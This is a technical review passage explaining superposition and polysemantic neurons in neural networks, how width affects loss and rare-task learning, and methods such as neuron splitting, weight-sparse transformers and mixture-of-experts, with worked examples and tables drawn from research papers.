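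Without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the network keeps only the *m* most important features, at right angles to one another. The ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active, because it turns the false readings they cause into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive false readings.

### When a feature is dropped, shared or given its own dimension

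The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues work it out for features that are each on with probability *p* and otherwise off. The network can store the two in opposite directions, so that *h* is 1 when only the first is on and −1 when only the second is on. Both readings are then correct unless the two features occur together, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as off. The expected error is 2*p*², compared with *p* if the network stores only the first feature, so storing both is better whenever *p* is below one half.

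The ReLU is essential here. The best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Weighting the same errors by importance produces all three possible outcomes. In the table, the first feature has an importance of 1, and the lowest weighted error in each row determines what happens to the second feature.

| Importance of second feature | Probability of each feature | Cost of storing only the first | Cost of storing only the second | Cost of sharing | Second feature |
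|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.044 | dropped |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | own dimension |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00275 | shares |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | shares |

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity. They found abrupt changes from one outcome to another, as their loss calculations predicted.

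The network had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When all features were always active, it kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by about 0.31, which a negative bias has to suppress. The arrangement also depends on how common each feature is. When one of five equally important features became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network switched from a pentagon to two opposite pairs and no longer stored the rare feature.

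Features that tend to occur together interfere with each other when their directions overlap, so the network learns to keep them apart where it can. In one experiment, 20 features formed two groups of ten, and all the features in a group were active at the same time. The network had ten dimensions and learned a separate set of nearly perpendicular directions for each group, with overlaps mainly between the groups. A researcher who tested it only on inputs from one group would find almost no superposition.

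### Doubling the number of dimensions

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with no overlaps has a dimensionality of 1. In an opposite pair the sum is 1 + 1, so each feature has half a dimension, and in a pentagon each has two-fifths. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same quantity under the name capacity. The total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so more room for one feature leaves less for the others.

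Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, which would allow 60 features in 30 dimensions. They report that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features learned, provided there are still many more features than dimensions. A network with 60 dimensions would therefore hold about 120 features in opposite pairs. Each feature would still share its dimension with one other, so widening the network would add features without reducing the interference on any of them.

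### Weak and strong superposition

Width has a different effect if a network already represents every feature. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies this case with a similar autoencoder, in which some features occur much more often than others. In weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, with little overlap between their directions. In strong superposition, it represents every feature, and their directions overlap.

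They controlled the strength of superposition by changing the weight decay, so they could compare weak and strong superposition on the same data. Ordinary weight decay shrank the directions of rare features to nearly zero, which produced weak superposition. A reversed version that pushed every direction towards length 1 produced strong superposition. Their largest experiment had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower losses.

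In weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features, so the loss depends on how often those features occur. Suppose a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −α, with α above 1. If the network perfectly represents the top *m* features out of a much larger number, the loss falls roughly as *m* to the power −(α − 1). With α = 1.5, for example, a network needs four times the width to halve its loss. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

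In strong superposition no features are dropped, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. If the axes are rotated so that one of two directions of length 1 lies along axis 1, the overlap is the other direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of that direction's *m* coordinates add up to 1, so if the directions are spread evenly, the squared overlap averages 1/*m*. A better arrangement can hardly lower this average when the number of directions, *n*, is much larger than *m*. Shi and colleagues explain that the squared overlaps must add up to at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*, and dividing by the number of pairs gives a minimum average of almost exactly 1/*m*.

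With 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is 0.001, and the typical overlap is its square root, about 0.032. With 4,000 dimensions, these numbers fall to 0.00025 and 0.016. An active feature adds an error to the reading of another in proportion to their overlap, and the loss squares that error. So quadrupling the width halves the typical overlap and cuts the loss to a quarter.

In the large experiment, Liu and colleagues tested three very different patterns of feature frequency. With strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of *m*, with exponents of −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89, all close to the predicted −1.

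The rule has an exception when frequencies fall very steeply. Only about *m*²/2 directions can keep their overlaps near the minimum, so any further features must overlap more. If α is above about 1.5, these rare features account for most of the remaining loss, which then falls roughly as *m* to the power −2(α − 1). The exception probably does not apply to a language model's tokens, because their frequencies have an α close to 1 and a typical vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, far below the limit of about 500,000 directions for 1,000 dimensions.

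### Less interference without an end to superposition

Superposition can persist even as the overlaps between features shrink. A model with 50,000 features and 4,000 dimensions still has more than 12 features per dimension, and it would need 50,000 dimensions to give each feature its own.

The wider model may also represent more features, which can erase the improvement. Suppose 40 other features are active at strength 1 while the network reads a feature that is absent. Their overlaps with it are positive or negative at random, so the errors partly cancel. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical false reading before the ReLU is √(40/1,000), or 0.2. With 4,000 dimensions, it would be 0.1. But if the wider network represents so many more features that 160 are active at a time, the false reading is √(160/4,000), which is 0.2 again. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the loss rose roughly in proportion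 to the average number of active features.

Extra width can therefore make room for more features, reduce interference between existing ones, or both. The result depends on how many useful features the network has not yet represented. Researchers set that number in the toy experiments, but it is unknown for language.

### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the final matrix that turns the last hidden vector into a score for every next token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*.

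They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text. Some of this loss would remain at any width, because the next word is often uncertain, so they fitted the loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks with width. The shrinking term fell as *m* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, quadrupling the width reduces this part of the loss to about 28% of its original value, compared with 25% under the exact 1/*m* rule. They inferred a similar exponent, −0.88 ± 0.06, for the Chinchilla models, which earlier researchers had used to study the best balance of model size and data.

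The match is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce it. Liu and colleagues mention a toy model in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors. Averaging those errors also makes the loss fall as 1/*m*, so we cannot distinguish superposition from copying by the exponent alone. They argue that this explanation applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, and language models probably don't have that much. The measured overlaps are weak evidence too, because random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*.

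Depth is a further complication, since the wider models in these families usually also have more layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that one part of the loss depends on width and another on depth. If designers keep width and depth in balance, both parts would shrink at similar rates, and a fit to width alone would combine them. In their review, Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output head but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

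### Neurons that become polysemantic by chance

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons as the result of a layer having too few neurons to give each feature its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) show that they can also appear when a layer has enough. They presented a later version as *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and describe this as a second cause that can operate alongside the first.

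Their network resembles the toy autoencoder but has at least as many neurons as features, and only one feature is active at a time. Training also penalizes the total activity of the hidden neurons. This penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, while training to represent the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size. The largest weight therefore grows while the others shrink, and each feature usually ends up on the neuron that happened to respond to it most strongly at the start.

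Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/*m*, where *m* is now the number of neurons. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU removes the interference and the neuron continues to represent both. With *n* features there are about *n*²/2 pairs, which gives roughly *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula closely.

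The formula's prediction for wider layers depends on whether the number of features also grows. The table gives the expected number of polysemantic neurons in each case, with their share of the layer in brackets.

| Neurons | 256 features at every width | As many features as neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 (25%) | 64 (25%) |
| 1,024 | 16 (1.6%) | 256 (25%) |
| 4,096 | 4 (0.1%) | 1,024 (25%) |

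With a fixed set of features, widening the layer gradually removes accidental sharing of neurons between features. Such sharing becomes unlikely only once the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, or about 65,000 neurons for 256 features. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the fraction of neurons that are polysemantic stays the same at every width.

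Lecomte and colleagues propose, but did not test, a remedy that takes less compute. An engineer would duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training. The hope is that each copy would take over one of the features.

The result may depend heavily on the rule that features never occur together. In a discussion of the report, one reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features were often active together, because an opposite pair would then cause errors that training could correct. The researchers agreed that this needed testing but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together. The activity penalty is also uncommon in practice, so another mechanism would have to make features settle on single neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured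 how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from chance and how much from a shortage of dimensions.

### From dimensions to neurons

The autoencoders of Elhage and of Liu cannot settle this, because their hidden vectors have no neurons in the usual sense. The network applies its ReLU only after mapping the hidden vector back to features. Rotating all the feature directions together would change the coordinates of the hidden vector but not the outputs, so it makes no sense to call a particular coordinate polysemantic or not. In a transformer's MLP, each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which makes its axis special. The 1/*m* rule therefore describes the space that neurons read from and write to. Explaining how features compete for the neurons themselves requires a separate account.

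Toy models that do contain such neurons can either drop features or share neurons among them at the same width, depending on how training weights errors. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled only half of the features. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, the network handled all of them. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

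In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), a layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The polysemantic ones seemed mainly to raise every output slightly, to reflect the chance that a feature was present. There were about as many of them as there were dimensions in the embedding, the layer's input vector. More neurons would not have helped with this, because the embedding had no further dimensions for them to carry. Adding neurons without widening the input should therefore leave the number of these polysemantic neurons about the same.

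### Overlap across the whole network

A measure that covers every layer would help to test whether overlap matters beyond the output head. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, propose one called gradient superposition. They calculate how the trained network's outputs respond to a tiny change in each input coordinate, then measure how similar the responses are for each pair of coordinates, averaged over many examples. The measure, *F*, combines these values into one number. It increases when different input coordinates affect the outputs in similar ways, but also when the responses are stronger, so it is not a count of features.

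Sun and colleagues trained small language models in 152 combinations of depth and width, across twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. At each budget, a wider model had to have fewer layers. At all five budgets of 10 million parameters or more, models with lower loss also had lower *F*, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative.

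The best shapes became both deeper and wider as the budget grew, but depth grew faster. According to the fit, a model with ten times the parameters should have about 2.9 times as many layers and 1.9 times the width. The 1/*m* rule gives a reason to widen a network, but it does not account for the layers lost at a fixed budget, and in these models those layers were often worth more than the added width.

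A low *F* does not prove that a network has separated its features well. Sun and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 1,000 features and two dimensions on datasets of different sizes. Its loss and *F* rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. But a predictor that ignores the input and always gives the average answer has an *F* of zero, and with the largest dataset, the network did slightly worse than that predictor. The language models were also small, and those with the same number of parameters did not all use the same amount of computation. Sun and colleagues suggest that better shapes amplify errors less, but note that confirming this would require changing the amplification while keeping the shape fixed.

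## Rare tasks: what larger models use the extra room for

In the toy autoencoders, a network without room for every feature could drop the least important ones. The same may happen to whole skills in language models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn separate skills in order of usefulness, so a larger network also learns less useful ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derive a similar ordering and argue that small models fail at rare tasks because training on common tasks keeps erasing what they learn about rare ones.

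### Skills in order of usefulness

Michaud and colleagues suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with twice the parameters learns twice as many quanta. The additional quanta are useful less often, so each reduces the average loss by less. If the quantum of rank *k* is useful with a probability proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), the loss above its minimum is proportional to the parameter count to the power −α.

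They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The data mixed 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. With α set to 0.4, doubling the parameters should remove about a quarter of the remaining loss. The average loss fell roughly as a power law, but each subtask had a rough network size below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded, and this size was smallest for common subtasks.

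When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on natural text, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of at just one. Their theory can explain this only if several quanta contribute to the same prediction, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete.

The theory also treats quanta as independent. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded when models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But tasks that combined several skills were usually learned after those skills, so usefulness alone may not determine the order.

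### When more data cannot replace size

A small model might lack a rare skill only because it has seen too few examples. To distinguish this from a limit set by model size, Huang and colleagues start from a standard formula that treats loss as the sum of an unavoidable minimum, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as data increases.

Suppose the size term is 0.4 for a small model and 0.2 for a large one. If limited data adds 0.1 for the large model, its total is 0.3, which the small model cannot reach even with unlimited data. If limited data adds 0.3 instead, the large model's total is 0.5, and the small model can match that total by training for longer. Huang and colleagues note that the formula may not hold for very long training, so they use it only to motivate their experiments.

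### Several tasks sharing one encoder

The toy network learns a mixture of regression tasks, usually 32. For each task, the network must output how far the input extends along certain directions, called the task's features, which no other task uses. A feature's strength is the error the network makes on that task by ignoring the feature.

A shared linear encoder compresses the 1,024 input numbers into *N* hidden numbers, so *N* is the network's width. A separate linear decoder for each task then computes the answer from those *N* numbers.

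Huang and colleagues define the utility of feature *j* of task *k* as

*u*ₖⱼ = *π*ₖ*λ*ₖⱼ

where *π*ₖ is the frequency of the task and *λ*ₖⱼ is the strength of the feature. They prove that the encoder with the lowest average loss keeps the *N* features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the examples and a rare task 15%, and each task has three features with strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The table shows which feature each extra unit of width adds and how much of each task's original error remains.

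| Width | Feature added | Utility | Common-task error left | Rare-task error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common, first | 0.850 | 27% | 100% |
| 2 | common, second | 0.213 | 8% | 100% |
| 3 | rare, first | 0.150 | 8% | 27% |
| 4 | common, third | 0.094 | 0% | 27% |
| 5 | rare, second | 0.038 | 0% | 8% |
| 6 | rare, third | 0.017 | 0% | 0% |

A network of width 2 could learn the first two rare-task features if it trained on that task alone. In the mixture, replacing the second common feature with the first rare one would add 0.213 to the loss and remove only 0.150. Raising the rare task's share of the examples can have the same effect as adding width. If that share were above 20%, the first rare feature would have a higher utility than the second common one, and a width of 2 would be enough to include it.

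Trained networks closely followed the predicted order. In the simplest test, every task had one feature of equal strength, so a network of width *N* should learn exactly the *N* most common tasks. The results matched this almost perfectly. Training for 1 million steps instead of 100,000 did not help narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of features when some tasks had more strong features than others. The third feature of a rare but complex task could come before a weaker feature of a more common one. The basic quantization model, by contrast, ranks skills by frequency of use.

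The encoder cannot use superposition to make room for rare features. In the autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, rare features could share dimensions because they seldom appeared together. For this encoder, every input has a component along every direction, and a rare feature is one the network seldom has to output. Two features that shared a direction would therefore interfere on every example. A language model may avoid some of this interference because many of its features are absent from most text.

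### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility ordering describes the best final encoder, but training still has to find that encoder from very few examples of the rare tasks, some of which made up only 0.25% of the data. To explain how width helps, Huang and colleagues analyse the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight changes that reduce the loss fastest.

Common tasks change the encoder only to the extent that it lacks their features. If δ is the total utility of the missing common features and *μ*₁ is the highest utility of any common feature, the size of the common tasks' gradient is at most 2√(*μ*₁δ). In the example, an encoder with the first two common features lacks only the third, so δ is 0.094 and the limit is about 0.57. For an encoder with all three, δ is zero, so the common task's gradient is also zero.

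A rare feature also has to survive later training on the common tasks. At width 2, the weaker of the two common features has a utility of 0.213, so it eventually replaces any rare feature that takes its place. At width 3, the weakest common feature would have a utility of only 0.094. The first rare feature can permanently replace it because the exchange lowers the average loss.

A single neuron can quickly lose its progress on a rare task. When the neuron is close to the common task's direction, each step on that task multiplies its small alignment with the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, about 82% of the alignment remains after 10 steps on the common task, but only 13% after 100. If the next rare example comes too late, the neuron has to start learning the rare task almost from the beginning.

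### Withholding a rare task

Huang and colleagues tested retention separately from frequency. They withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch. With batches of 512 and a rare task that makes up 0.06% of the data, one batch receives about 20 rare examples every 64 steps, or about 390 every 1,280 steps. The overall frequency is the same, so the utility ordering predicts the same final encoder for both schedules.

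The encoder's score measures how much of the rare task's signal it captured, from 0 for a random encoder to 1 for a perfect one. In narrow networks, the score rose after each batch of rare examples and fell back almost to zero before the next. Wider networks kept enough of the signal between batches to build on it with the next one. Longer gaps between batches lowered the final score at every width, but far more in narrow networks, and had little effect on the frequent tasks.

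This is the strongest evidence for the retention account, because frequency cannot explain the difference. But the schedules also differ in how much they update the encoder in total. The optimizer rescales its steps and limits large gradients, so a batch with 20 times as many rare examples does not move the encoder 20 times as far. Some of the loss at long gaps may come from these smaller total updates.

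Larger models also tend to forget less when trained on new material. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models of different sizes to the same loss on English text and then trained them on Spanish. The larger models lost less of their English. In a similar experiment with mathematical text, penalizing changes in the model's predictions on its original training data reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

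### Rare tasks in language models

To see whether the same pattern occurs in language models, Huang and colleagues trained five sizes of OLMo, an open model design, on up to 210 billion tokens. The four largest models have the same depth.

| Model name | Actual parameters | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 16 | 192 | 8 |
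| 300M | 371 million | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 16 | 4,096 | 32 |

They inserted two artificial tasks into the training text. For each task, they chose 100 random tokens and assigned them hidden values from 0 to 99, using each value once. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label that indicates whether the first has the smaller value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that "address" has a smaller value than "analyze". In modular addition, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. They trained models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so a model could pass only by working out the hidden values.

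The frequency of these tasks ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a full run. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and did well on the unseen pairs. For modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies moved from memorizing examples to applying the rule. Spacing the comparison examples further apart at the same overall frequency again made learning worse.

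Size did not always change what a model could learn. When the comparison task appeared at frequencies from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, though the larger models needed less data to reach that point. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another while the larger ones kept improving.

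In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold for facts. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. Models below a certain size recalled almost none of the facts, while somewhat larger models recalled more than 60%. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

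Their explanation resembles the utility ordering, in that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. Discarding some of the biographies therefore helped small models, because each remaining fact became more frequent. But their theory describes models that have finished learning, so it does not test whether interference during training causes the threshold.

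### Task features inside the models

Huang and colleagues also looked for the information a model would need to solve each task. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer's residual stream that represents a token's place in the hidden order. When they replaced its value with one from another example, the model gave the answer that the new order implied 96% of the time, so the model was using this direction to make its comparisons.

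To measure this feature in other models, they tried to predict the hidden order from the top 50 principal components of each model's activity. For modular addition, they counted periodic patterns, which previous research had found in networks that had learned the rule. Larger models and models trained at higher task frequencies learned both kinds of feature faster, and models with more of these features did better on unseen pairs. The periodic patterns were counted across all layers, so the 4M model, with half as many layers as the others, had fewer places where they could appear.

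### Interference from ordinary text

Huang and colleagues measured gradients in the 20M, 300M and 1B models, with 100 comparison examples appearing every 100 batches. They analysed the neurons with the largest gradients in the first MLP layer. They calculated the direction that would best improve performance on the comparison task, then measured its cosine similarity with the gradient from all the other text. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

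The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02, in the 1B model. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task direction much less in the larger model. When comparison examples were present, the similarity between the whole batch's gradient and the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model, and it fluctuated widely from batch to batch in the 20M model.

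These numbers fit the theory only loosely. A positive similarity means that ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task on average, which should help the model learn it. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to random collisions, and the large spread supports that explanation. Cosine similarity also does not measure the size of a gradient, so it cannot show whether the gradients from common tasks had weakened.

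The number of dimensions could account for much of the difference. Random directions overlap less in a larger space, and each first-layer neuron has 2,048 inputs in the 1B model but 192 in the 20M model. For the same number of neurons, this alone should reduce typical random overlap by a factor of about 3.3, while the measured spread fell by a factor of about 4.5. If this explanation is right, extra dimensions would reduce interference even if the model had not first mastered the common tasks.

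Huang and colleagues describe their explanation as incomplete. Larger models can also represent more complicated functions and learn from fewer examples, and all three effects may contribute. The researchers did not test larger language models or models trained far beyond the usual amount of data. They varied task complexity only in the toy network, because complexity is hard to define for natural tasks. More extreme task frequencies might also produce different behaviour.

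### Shared directions and single neurons

The results suggest that added width does more than produce copies, since copies of common-task features would not help with a rare task. But they do not show that individual neurons become dedicated to rare tasks. Huang and colleagues describe tasks as competing for neurons, but their theorem is about dimensions. As in the toy autoencoders, the toy network's best possible loss depends only on the space its hidden units span together, not on how features align with single units.

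One small simulation did produce dedicated neurons. A common task made up 90% of the examples and a rare task 10%. When the network had one neuron, the common task dominated, but when it had two, each specialized in a different task. But this network had a gate that divided the work between neurons, which probably contributed to this specialization.

In the language models, Huang and colleagues call the neurons with the largest gradients "task neurons", but a neuron with a large gradient may also serve other tasks. They intervened on whole MLP layers to find which ones the comparison task depended on most, and did not test these neurons one at a time. Ablating a dedicated neuron should damage performance on the comparison task and leave other predictions nearly unchanged. Neurons that respond to a rare domain such as code would be more direct evidence of specialization than features that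 appear only in larger models, because those features could still be spread over many neurons.

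## More neurons with the same number of weights

Widening a network normally adds weights as well as neurons, so either could cause a change in what the neurons do. Researchers can separate the two by giving each neuron fewer connections as the number of neurons grows. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting the neurons of small trained classifiers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trains language models in which most weights are zero. Mixture-of-experts models instead add both neurons and weights but use only a small part of them for each token.

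### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer until it has nearly stopped improving. They then replace each hidden neuron with α copies and divide its input connections among them, so that no two copies of the same neuron share an input.

Suppose a layer has 8 neurons with 32 inputs each, for a total of 256 input weights. With α = 2, it becomes a layer of 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, so there are still 256 input weights. Each copy also keeps the original neuron's outgoing weights. If the network has one output, there are now 16 outgoing weights instead of 8, so the researchers delete the 8 smallest weights in the two layers to restore the total. They then train the split network and the original for the same length of time and compare them.

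The split changes what the network computes, because each copy applies its ReLU to only part of the original sum. If one half of a neuron's inputs contributes 3 and the other half −4, the original neuron outputs 0, but one of the two copies outputs 3. Further training lets the copies develop different roles. Lecomte and colleagues had proposed a similar treatment for polysemantic neurons but had not tested it.

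The researchers know every feature in the first task. Each input is a list of on-off values in groups of four. Each group is one feature, and the network must decide whether any group has all four values on. With 8 groups and 8 neurons, the unsplit network was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the split kept the inputs of each group together, and to 88.7% when it divided them at random.

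Kong and colleagues explain the benefit of random splits by counting collisions, in which one neuron reads all the inputs of two different groups. After a split, a neuron reads any given input with probability about 1/α, so it reads all the inputs of two groups of size *k* with probability about 1/α²ᵏ. Since there are α times as many neurons, the number of collisions falls by a factor of α²ᵏ⁻¹, which is 128 for α = 2 and *k* = 4.

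The same calculation suggests why random splits did worse than grouped ones. A split neuron has about a 1 in 16 chance of receiving all four inputs of a particular group. With 16 such neurons, the chance that none of them can detect that group on its own is more than 1 in 3.

Kong and colleagues used total feature capacity to measure interference. This is the sum of the features' dimensionalities, as defined by Elhage and colleagues. With 8 groups and 8 original neurons, capacity rose from 3.9 to 7.0 for grouped splits and 6.8 for random ones. The average cosine similarity between the neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 for grouped splits and 0.17 for random ones. When the researchers varied the number of neurons, accuracy improved more when these measures changed more.

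Some of this improvement follows directly from the split, because adding neurons raises the upper limit on total capacity. Two copies of the same neuron also start with a cosine similarity of zero because they receive different inputs. A more direct test traced the connections that the network used for each group. Networks with grouped splits generally had a smaller share of connections used for two or more groups.

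### Larger gains when neurons are scarce

Kong and colleagues also split neurons in classifiers for photographs and pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-100, the classifiers received vectors from CLIP, a pretrained image model. The table shows their accuracy and that of a control in which copies of a neuron could receive the same inputs.

| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Random split | Control with overlapping inputs |
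|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

The gain almost disappears once the original network has enough neurons. It also depends on how much the network has to represent. With 10 neurons, random splitting added 0.8 percentage points when the classifier had to distinguish 40 categories and 5.9 points when it had to distinguish 100. In the task with known features, the gain for 8 neurons grew with the number of groups up to about 16 and then levelled off. We would expect this if splitting helps by reducing interference, though the smallest cases can be described more simply. A layer of four neurons summarizes every image in four numbers, and splitting gives the output layer at least eight.

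Kong and colleagues conclude from the control that added width reduces collisions only if the copies have separate inputs. But with four neurons, the control did just as well as the proper split. Its worse results in wider networks could have another cause. When two copies each keep a random half of the inputs, about a quarter of the original connections are missing from both, so the control loses part of what the network had learned. The collision calculation also allows inputs to overlap, so it predicts a benefit for the control too.

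The method also helped when Kong and colleagues trained a convolutional network together with the classifier. In a five-layer classifier for ImageNet, the gains were at most 1.3 points. None of these networks was a transformer or a language model, and the widest layer had only 128 neurons before splitting. The researchers describe the method as a proof of concept.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

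Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and let training determine which connections to keep. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the proportion of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

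This method can make a model wider while keeping its number of nonzero weights the same. If 1,000 neurons have 10,000 nonzero input weights in total, each has 10 on average. With 2,000 neurons, the average falls to five.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of 0.15 when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activity. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights in it. They averaged the sizes across tasks with a geometric mean, which keeps a few large circuits from dominating the result. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100.

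The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Some of this difference arises because circuit size is measured in connections instead of units. If ten neurons take input from the same ten dimensions, a dense model has 100 connections between them, but a sparse model might have 15. A smaller circuit therefore doesn't necessarily have fewer neurons or neurons that are more specialized.

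Individual circuits give better evidence of specialization. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The researchers checked this circuit's units on general training data and found that some, but not all, were monosemantic.

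For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of layers and nonzero weights improved both. Gao and colleagues note that the wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and that each neuron has fewer connections.

Sparse models still had redundant and unused units. In a circuit for counting nested brackets, one attention layer mostly amplified a signal from the layer before it. The researchers could remove the later layer from the circuit if they strengthened the earlier signal. Training also left many neurons permanently inactive.

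Gao and colleagues struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Training on more data improved predictions but usually made the circuits larger. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work. The researchers suggest that much greater width might solve this, since their models had thousands of dimensions, while the tools that extract features from dense models often use millions.

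*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had roles that could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

### Adding neurons as experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many MLPs, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and only the few that score highest run. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are switched off for any given token. The total number of weights grows with the number of experts, but the computation per token can stay nearly the same.

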